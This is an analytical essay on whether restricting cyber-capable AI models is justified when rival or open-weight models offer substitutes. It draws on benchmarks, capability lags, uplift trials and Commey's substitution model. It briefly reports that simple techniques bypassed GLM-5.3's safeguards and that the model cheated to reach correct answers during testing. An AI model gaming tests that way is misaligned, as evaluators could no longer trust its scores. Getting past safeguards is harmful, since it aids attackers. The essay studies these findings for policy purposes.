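A critic who points to a rival's hosted model has more to prove than one who points to an open-weight model. The critic has to show that the hosted model performs the harmful task for someone with an ordinary account and with the safeguards on. Even then, the evidence can be out of date within days, because the provider may fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A hosted rival mostly shows that another company has built the capability. That can embarrass a developer that advertised its model as unique, but it doesn't establish that attackers can use the capability.

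A critic who cites an open-weight model has to show that the likely attackers have the skill and hardware to run it, and that it does the task reliably enough. If both are true, the evidence is strong and lasting. Open weights are therefore better evidence against a restriction aimed at professional criminals or states than against one aimed at attackers with less skill or hardware.

The order can reverse for novices. Someone who can't operate a server gets little from a 1.56-terabyte download but can easily type a request into a hosted model with poor safeguards. The hosted model is the better substitute for that person as long as its safeguards stay poor.

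### Matched for one side only

Attackers and defenders may need different things from a model, so another model can be a substitute for one group but not the other. An attacker who can try a thousand companies may be content with a model that succeeds one time in ten. A defender patching a hospital's systems needs fixes that work nearly every time and don't break anything. Attackers can also ignore licences and data protection rules, use stolen accounts and run models with the safeguards removed. If attackers already have a substitute and defenders don't, a restriction mainly takes the capability away from defenders, and critics have their strongest case that it is unjustified.

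A substitute can also be available to defenders but not to attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. A bank that has registered with OpenAI may have a good substitute for Anthropic's restricted model, while an attacker who can't pass either company's checks has none. Defenders can sometimes manage with a weaker model too, because they have their own source code and know how their systems fit together. A critic could therefore be right that security teams all over the world already have the capability, and the restriction could still be keeping it from the attackers it was meant to stop.

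## Measuring whether a capability is matched

To show that a capability is matched, someone has to test the restricted model and its supposed substitute on the same tasks. Researchers mostly do this by comparing benchmark scores, by testing an open-weight model after adapting it for misuse, or by running controlled trials with people. Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or not, which keeps the mathematics manageable, but real tests produce scores, and someone has to decide how close the substitute's score must be to the restricted model's to count as adequate.

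### Benchmark indices and capability lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing models, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. A plain average works badly because testers have rarely run every model on every benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together from the models' successes and failures. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time.

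To turn scores into a capability lag, an analyst counts the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until someone publishes better weights, figures from release day slightly understate how far behind open-weight models are.

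AISI produced its July 2026 estimate for hacking skills in a similar way. It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require over ten years' experience, with five attempts at each task and a cap on the amount of text per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

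AISI pointed out several weaknesses in this estimate. AISI had few simulated networks, so it treated the seven-month end of the range as weaker evidence. When a model stalled halfway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or had failed to keep a long plan going. The tests covered only cyber skills, so the result can't be applied to biology or other fields. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so reliably solving one more would raise a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. Expert-level results matter most in arguments about restricting the strongest models.

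Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly somewhat shorter. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI put the May 2026 gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can handle. It also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' rate, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open-weight models can. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about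 11 months.

Such extrapolations are fragile. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* took its title from a trend line that showed open models' lag reaching zero on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Doubleword had also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks, and that average was almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up was in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two.

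### One model, several lags

The lag also depends on which tests the analyst chooses, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index and matches GLM-5.2 with a closed model only 3.4 months older. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability with that of a model released the previous December.

| Tests | Who compared | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
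|---|---|---|---|
| General index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber index | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall index | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

A critic could cite the top row and a developer the bottom one, and both would be quoting accurately. The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model towards tests they have seen, or accidentally train it on the answers.

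An average lag is weak evidence about a single restricted capability. It measures how quickly open-weight models caught up with earlier closed models that the public could use, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a lag counted from the announcement would be six weeks too short.

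Informed people can also disagree about whether a particular gap has closed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August 2026, so that level predates Mythos Preview. Yet *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), said that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Both can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

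### Worst-case testing

Benchmarks usually test a model as its developer released it. A worst-case test instead estimates what an open-weight model could do after a skilled person adapted it for misuse. The tester adapts the model as well as possible, measures it on tasks that stand in for the harm, and runs other available models on the same tasks to see how much the adapted model adds beyond what those models can already do.

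*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models before releasing it. Even after adaptation, gpt-oss did worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. It was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology, and this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

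A worst-case test shows only what that tester could get out of the model. Another tester with more money, better data or another year of published research might get more out of the same weights. However, Tse and colleagues point out that adapting the largest open-weight models takes expertise as well as hardware, so most people could not repeat what OpenAI did.

The method is still sound, but the 2025 results are out of date because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have appeared since. The government tests of 2026 are a much better guide to what people can now download, but they are less severe. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

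Even without adaptation, the results of safeguard tests depend on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks or on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Novices who could not adapt a model would therefore get considerably more harmful help from GLM-5.3 than from a Claude model of similar ability.

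A worst-case test would be particularly useful for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. Those scores are for the model as Moonshot AI trained it, so they don't show how easily a skilled user could train the missing ability back in.

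### Controlled trials with people

Benchmarks test the model alone, but a developer that restricts a model is usually worried about what people would do with it. A controlled trial measures this directly by comparing the success rates of people with and without the model, and the difference is the model's uplift. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because volunteers who choose to use AI may be more capable or more determined to begin with.

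Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a preregistered, randomized trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They assigned 153 novices either to work with AI models or to rely on the ordinary internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

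The models may still have been useful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. So few people completed the whole set of tasks that, by a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the completion rate only about a quarter of the time.

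The models are also well over a year old. More importantly, the trial used a baseline without AI, and such a trial can't show whether a restricted model helps novices more than rival models do.

Adding a third group that uses an open-weight model would solve this, but it would require a much larger trial. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 20% with the open-weight model and 25% with the restricted one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20%, researchers need about 200 people in each group. To detect the difference between 20% and 25%, they need about 1,100 in each. Rival models usually differ from each other by less than having AI differs from having none, so trials that compare rivals need far more people. Trials that large are close to unaffordable in a physical laboratory, so critics and developers both use benchmarks instead.

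### False matches and false gaps

Tests can make two models look equal when they aren't, or different when they are about equally useful. False matches often come from saturated tests, where the best models score so close to the maximum that a stronger model can't score much higher. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Mythos Preview at 99.5% on one set of school competition problems, but at 41.7% and 80.1% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* points out that the four benchmarks that defined the leading models in mid-2023 reflected what models could do then, which was mostly answering simple questions. Nearly every serious model would look matched on those tests today.

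A tester's failure to draw out a model's full ability is harder to spot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long a human would need to complete them. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Two identical models could therefore look very different if a tester gave one of them the larger budget. Prompts also affect results. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. A tester can therefore find a gap that doesn't exist by putting too little effort into the substitute, or miss a real one by putting too little into the restricted model.

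Testers can also measure the wrong version. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders first see it, and may not change its name. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, and AISI warned that later versions of the same model can change its estimates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces some claims that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview to an early version of Mythos Preview. Open-weight models have a similar problem because people often run compressed copies to save memory. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI seems to serve one to its customers. To check that compression had not seriously degraded the model, CAISI reproduced some of Z.AI's published results.

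**Testing with the answer already known** produces some of the most misleading matches. A tester who shows a model a short piece of code and asks what is wrong with it has already done most of the searching. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the flaw that Kapoor and colleagues showed them, but neither had to find it among thousands of harmless functions. The same caution applies to AISLE's result that small open-weight models could recognise flaws Anthropic had publicised. Models can also obtain answers improperly during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this when the security company Irregular tested it, so a score that counts only correct answers could overrate the model.

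A test can still be fair if it gives the model a hint that real attackers would also have. Epoch AI's list of findings includes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes helped show where the flaws were, but real attackers could read them too, because they were public before they reached users. The study was a fair test of attacking recently fixed software, but not of finding unknown flaws.

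### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code) and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model checks every function and finds all 10 flaws, but wrongly flags half of the 9,990 sound functions. That makes 4,995 false alarms, so only 10 of its 5,005 alerts are real, or about 0.2%. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions, it raises about 100 false alarms, and about 9% of its alerts are real.

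| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real flaws found | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check every alert at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,995 | 10 | 0.2% | 1,251 hours |
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% | 27 hours |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 hours |

All three models detected every flawed function, so they would have scored 100% if the tester had shown them only the 10 flawed ones. A program that calls every function flawed would have scored the same. Adding 10 sound functions wouldn't have helped much, because the worst model would have raised about 15 alerts, 10 of them correct, and looked quite useful.

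False alerts hurt attackers less than defenders, because attackers need only one real flaw. If they check the alerts in random order, they can expect to reach the first real one after about 455 alerts from the worst model, or roughly 114 hours of work, and after about 10 from the middle one, or two and a half hours. A determined gang might accept 114 hours, which would make the worst model a workable substitute for them. It probably isn't one for a volunteer who maintains free software and has to deal with all 5,005 alerts.

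The calculation assumes that a person checks each alert. If the scaffold can confirm a flaw automatically, for instance by making the program crash, false alarms use up computer time instead of a person's. A model that is good at building working attacks is therefore also better at finding flaws, and Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms were among Mythos Preview's more important advantages in finding them. A fair test of whether a small model matches a restricted one needs to include automatic checks in both set-ups or neither.

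Testers who ignore cost can get the comparison wrong in either direction. The useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. A $10 attempt that works half the time costs $20 per success, while a $1 attempt that works one time in fifty costs $50, not counting the cost of checking failures. A tester who looks only at the price per attempt will therefore overrate the weaker model. Giving both models the same number of tokens can cause the opposite error when one is much cheaper. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, at advertised prices, so an attacker could give GLM-5.2 about two and a half times as many attempts for the same money.

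### Who makes the comparisons

Nearly everyone who publishes these comparisons has something to gain from the result. The developer of a restricted model benefits if the model looks unique, since that justifies the restriction and advertises the product. Developers of open-weight models benefit if their models look close behind. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Security companies that sell their own scaffolds benefit if cheap public models are good enough, because the scaffold then looks like the valuable part.

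Government institutes are the best placed to make a fair comparison, because they have no model to sell and some developers let them test closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. But they aren't entirely disinterested. CAISI, an American agency, compares American models with Chinese ones while the two countries compete over AI, and the institutes need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Publishing the test set-up helps, because others can then rerun at least the open-weight half of the comparison.

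Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve more trust. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and still reports a lag of more than four months. Anthropic's statement that comparable open-weight models had arrived goes only partly against its interest. It weakens the case for continuing to restrict Mythos-level hacking skills, but it also makes the company's earlier warning look correct and draws attention to a competitor's poor safeguards.

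Critics outside these organisations usually can't use the restricted model. They can test the substitute thoroughly, but they have to compare it with the scores and examples that the developer chose to publish. Reproducing those examples is a hard test if they are the model's most impressive successes, but a substitute may pass because the developer has already disclosed where the flaws were. An outsider can find out whether the disclosure helped only by running both models on code that nobody has searched before.

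## Safety reasons to restrict a capability that others have

Even if a fair test shows that other models match a restricted capability, the restriction can still delay people who might misuse it and don't have a substitute. Usually there are some such people. If there were none, it would be hard to answer the critic's argument that the restriction prevents little harm and that a developer who cared about safety would see this and lift it.

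Commey's model of withholding is about this delay and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers don't go to that trouble, but their numbers grow when public access gets cheaper. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software. They often can't get a withheld model by the means sophisticated adversaries use.

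### What a release adds for each group

Each group has a substitution rate, λ, which measures how quickly its members find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. Commey assumes that the daily chance of finding one doesn't depend on how long someone has already looked. Sophisticated adversaries have a baseline rate of 0.95 a year, so they take 1/0.95 years on average, or about 13 months. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and take about 17 months.

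The effect of a release follows in three steps.

1. An adversary's chance of finding a substitute on a given day is 0.95/365, or about 0.26%. The chance of finding none for a whole year is therefore 0.9974 multiplied by itself 365 times, which is about 0.39. With steps much shorter than a day, the chance of finding none by time t becomes e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.
2. If the developer releases the model, everyone in the group has the capability at time t. The release only makes a difference to those who would otherwise still be without it, which is a share of e^(−λt).
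3. Multiplying that share by q, the usefulness of the capability to the group, gives the capability that the release adds by time t: q·e^(−λt).

The table uses Commey's baseline rates for the first two groups and sets q to 1 for everyone. The rate for opportunists is only an example, since Commey treats it as roughly zero.

| Group | Rate per year | Added at six months | Added at one year | Added at three years |
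|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

After one year, a release adds e^(−0.95), or 0.39, for sophisticated adversaries and e^(−0.70), or 0.50, for defenders. Defenders gain about 28% more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. This supports the critic, since the restriction hinders defenders more than it does the most capable attackers.

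Opportunists gain nearly the full amount because hardly any of them would have found a substitute on their own. After three years, the restriction makes little difference to the other two groups but still keeps the capability from most opportunists.

How much this matters depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose one unit does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Counting only those two groups, a release has a net benefit of 0.11 after a year. Opportunists gain 0.95 units, so they would cancel that benefit if each unit did only 12% as much harm in their hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands.

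Which group gains more from a release can also change. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release would add 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders, because defenders would already be finding substitutes faster. Commey also gives a case in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from the release, because the capability is five times as useful to them.

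The critic's best reply is that opportunists may have substitutes too. A substitution rate near zero is plausible for them if the only comparable model is stolen, or is open-weight but needs a rack of specialised chips. It is much less plausible if a hosting company offers the open-weight model cheaply with poor safeguards. The second step of the critic's argument therefore fails when only well-resourced people can use the substitute, but largely succeeds when anyone with a credit card can.

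### When a defender-first window works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. The head start helps only if they deploy protections before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey calculates the chance of this from the defenders' deployment rate μ, the adversaries' substitution rate λ and the length of the window τ.

Deployment and substitution are in a race. One or the other happens at a combined rate of μ+λ, so the chance that at least one has happened by the end of the window is 1−e^(−(μ+λ)τ). Whenever the first of them happens, the chance that it is deployment is μ/(μ+λ). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the window succeeds:

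μ/(μ+λ) · (1−e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months to find a substitute (λ = 4) and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish first is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the chance that at least one side finishes within the year is 1−e^(−4.5), or 98.9%. Multiplied together, these give the window about an 11% chance of success. Keeping it open forever would raise that only to 11.1%, whereas doubling the speed of deployment would raise it to about 20%. With the baseline rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for substitution, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.

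If a capability is already available elsewhere, temporarily restricting it can give defenders a head start only over attackers who don't yet have a substitute.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make a stronger case for windows by looking at the race to fix or exploit a single flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and build a working attack, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. At the weekly success rates they assume for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average and a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the defender ships first on average.

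In one model, giving attackers and defenders increasingly capable AI makes attacks more frequent and barely improves the overall outcome for defenders. In the same model, giving defenders Mythos Preview about 168 days before everyone else makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once.

This result depends on attackers staying one generation behind for the whole window. At Commey's baseline rate, the chance that they would still have no substitute after 168 days is about 65%, and at a rate of 4 it is 16%. Landolt and colleagues took their success rates from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and had to assume the size of the loss from delay. They are more confident that a window helps than about how long it should be. When they varied the success rates within the panel's range of disagreement, a window remained the best choice in 80 to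 95% of runs.

The main practical objection is that patching is slow. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws through Project Glasswing to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment applied patches at least monthly.

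A public patch can even help attackers, who can use it to build an exploit before users install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 did this for Firefox with only about $1,000 of computing. A developer that counts patches written rather than patches installed will overestimate how much its period of restriction has achieved.

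### Comparing the policies

Commey scores four policies on social welfare, adding the benefits of access and subtracting misuse, delay and irreversible losses. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window followed by public release scores highest at −1.07, followed by open weights with default safeguards (−1.11), controlled access (−1.46) and open weights with minimal restrictions (−1.96).

These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data, so the scores don't establish which policy is actually best. Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came first 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with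 wider ones.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Controlled access was the best option in 25% of combinations in the quarter where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and in 13% in the quarter where they found them fastest. Misuse by opportunists mattered more, since controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations where such misuse was lowest and in 38% where it was highest. In this model, availability elsewhere weakens the case for a restriction but doesn't eliminate it.

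Nobody has measured the substitution rates that would settle whether such a restriction improves safety. They can't be read off capability lags, which only show when a comparable model came out. A lag of five months would give a rate of 12/5, or 2.4 a year, but a criminal group may steal a comparable model earlier, and a small hospital may not manage to run one for years.

### The objection that restriction mostly delays defenders

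Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, objects that attackers have little reason to rely on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for misuse and block it. They can instead take open-weight models that are only a few months behind, strip out the safety training and tune them for attacks. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so withholding the best models from them wastes these advantages.

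*Asymmetry by Design* recommends restricting the riskiest capabilities to selected defenders, but it warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI capabilities that defenders have been denied. It suggests that developers may prefer to promote wide access once open models match their own.

People who are denied access may also switch to something less safe. In a 2025 survey that Gomes cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

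The objection is strongest when defenders can quickly use their access to protect systems. Commey tested this by giving attackers and defenders the weights at the same time but letting each side take a different amount of time to use them. Immediate release beat a defender-first window only when defenders were faster. A software company that can fix its own code in days probably meets that condition, but a water utility that patches once a quarter does not.

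Saxe's proposal for hosted models is also more moderate than the title suggests. It would make them widely available with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. The proposal is a strong argument against admitting only a few dozen organisations, but a much weaker one against offering a model to everyone and blocking its most dangerous uses. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open weights, and concedes that this would help attackers, but argues that widespread dependence on Chinese models would be worse. That is a separate issue from whether a restriction delays defenders.

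### Doubt about the match

A developer may restrict a capability because it isn't sure that the alternative available elsewhere is as good. Suppose a restriction prevents 100 units of harm if the alternative is worse and none if it is as good, and legitimate users lose 10 units of benefit in both cases. A developer that is 80% sure the alternative is as good should expect the restriction to prevent 20 units of harm, so restricting makes sense. At 95% confidence, the expected reduction in harm is only 5 units, which no longer justifies the lost benefit.

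The differing assessments of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues and by Barry left room for this kind of doubt.

However, a developer can always claim some doubt and choose whatever figure it likes for the possible harm. It is also better placed than anyone to reduce the doubt, because it can run both models on the same tasks. Doubt is therefore a good reason to restrict the capability for the weeks or months that testing takes, but a poor one if the developer never runs the tests.

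### Ease of use and scale

Two models may both be capable of a task, but one may make it much easier. If the task takes an expert a week with the substitute but a novice only an afternoon with the restricted model, the restricted model lets many more people do it and lets an expert carry it out against many more targets.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that AI agents lower the skill needed for attacks enough to make industrial-scale crime possible. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which one attacker reportedly used AI to break into hundreds of internal servers at nine Mexican government organisations and take hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months. A skilled team could have done this without AI, but AI allowed one person to do it quickly.

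Safeguards can prevent harm for the same reason even when experts know how to remove them. Commey's model illustrates this with assumed figures. In it, default safeguards on an open-weight model do nothing against sophisticated adversaries but deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and they make defenders' work 13% less effective.

One objection is that better tools haven't caused the disasters people predicted. Saxe observed in July 2026 that AI had been able to write convincing scams for years without transforming crime. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert had expected more incidents, but as existing trends accelerating rather than a sudden jump in risk. After the wave of serious flaws and reported hacks in October, Lambert largely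 stood by this view, but nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

Speeding up attacks can still do a lot of damage, so this objection mostly counts against the more dramatic warnings. Critics of a restriction have a better argument when the substitute is just as easy to use. Once a cheap open-weight model can carry out a whole attack for a novice, ease of use is no longer a reason to restrict other models.

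### Several suppliers and the example set for rivals

A restriction by one company may achieve little when several others supply the same capability, but the effects of their restrictions add up. In Commey's model, when a group has several independent ways of getting a substitute, its total rate of getting one is the sum of the separate rates. Suppose attackers can try four suppliers, each with a rate of 0.25 a year, for a total of 1. After a year, 37% of the attackers still have no substitute. That share rises to 47% if one supplier closes its route, 61% if two do, 78% if three do, and 100% if all four do.

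Closing each additional source of a capability helps more than closing the one before, so a restriction that looks nearly pointless alone can be worthwhile as part of a joint effort. This could apply to rival hosted models with good but imperfect safeguards, because an attacker banned by one provider has to start again with another.

Closing all the other routes to a capability doesn't help once one supplier has published weights that attackers can easily run, because everyone still has a substitute. Saxe doubts that the necessary cooperation will ever happen, since the United States and China would have to agree more than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

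A developer might still hope that its restriction will persuade rivals to do the same. If a restriction prevents no attacks itself but has a 10% chance of persuading a rival to hold back a model that would cause 200 attacks, it prevents 20 on average. Voluntary restraint has a precedent in computer security. Landolt and colleagues describe how giving software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it became the industry norm.

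The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Z.AI gave security partners a two-week head start with GLM-5.3, much as American companies had done, but Axios reported that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to get better at finding flaws. The similarity doesn't show that Z.AI was following anyone's example, since it may have had its own reasons.

Norm-setting is also the hardest of these reasons to disprove. If rivals follow, the developer can claim credit, and if they don't, it can say the norm needs more time. Rivals may also see the restriction as a chance to win customers, which could lead them to release the capability sooner.

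### What nobody can undo

A developer can later lift a restriction but can't take back published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) uses this loss of control as the starting point for deciding what export rules can still achieve.

Commey includes this as a one-time cost. When a state adversary already has the capability, safeguarded open weights are better than controlled access only if their net yearly benefit exceeds the discount rate times the additional one-time cost. At the baseline values of 0.35 and 0.38, that threshold is about 0.13 units a year. A small gain for defenders would not justify publishing the weights, even though publishing them would give the state nothing new.

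Irreversibility is a good reason to withhold weights but a weak reason to refuse hosted access, which a provider can suspend. It is also a weak reason when someone else has already published an equally capable model, because most of the permanent loss has already happened. Waiting can do permanent damage too. If criminals steal patients' records from a hospital that couldn't find its own security flaws without the model, lifting the restriction later won't get the records back.

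### Legal liability

A developer may fear that victims will sue it if an attacker uses its model. Their lawyers will want to know which model the attacker used, and a court may hold its developer liable even if another model would have worked as well. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies liable when they deploy modified models, and that people who cause foreseeable harm through large-scale misuse may face civil and criminal claims.

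Many parties can also share responsibility for an attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to one. A developer that expects investigators to review its decisions after an attack has a reason to be careful, whatever its rivals do.

The objection is that this protects the company and not the public. If the attacker uses a rival's model, the victim is no better off. A developer that restricts only for this reason has an honest and understandable motive, but not a sincere safety motive, because it doesn't believe the restriction reduces harm. Liability could still improve safety if it applied to every supplier, since all of them would then have a reason to restrict. Gomes points out that liability gives commercial companies incentives but doesn't address non-commercial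 misuse.

### What to expect from a sincere developer

Each of these reasons commits a developer to something that outsiders can look for.

| Reason | What the developer would do | What it would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying opportunists | Block what novices can't easily do elsewhere and admit vetted users | Evidence of who lacks a substitute, and how often the block stops legitimate work |
| Defender-first window | Choose defenders whose fixes protect many people, and help them deploy the fixes | Dated totals of flaws reported, patched and protected against in practice |
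| Doubt about the match | Test the substitute as thoroughly as its own model, and repeat the test when a better one appears | The test set-up, the scores and the result that would end the restriction |
| Ease and scale | Compare how novices do with each model | Success rates, time taken and cost per success |
| Several suppliers | Support rules that would bind itself as well as its rivals | Its estimate of what the restriction achieves alone and with others |
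| Example for rivals | Set terms that a rival could copy | Who has followed, and when it will reconsider if nobody does |
| Irreversibility | Withhold the weights but offer hosted access where it can | A separate reason for any limit on hosted access |
| Liability | Restrict the uses that expose it to claims | A plain statement that legal risk was part of the decision |

A developer can't always publish everything at once. Anthropic withheld details of its partners' findings because attackers could use them before people installed the patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that the public then has to trust the company.

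Outsiders need totals and dates to judge a window, and these help attackers much less than technical details do, but they have to be accurate. The security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws had received only two bulk updates in about five months, so its dates didn't show when each finding had appeared there.

Commey recommends that developers also write down in advance what would make them reconsider: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, or a failure to deploy the promised protection. New weights or cheaper computing could give opportunists a substitute. A failure to deploy the protection would mean that defenders' early access to the model had not made the public safer.

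## What a restriction reveals about motive

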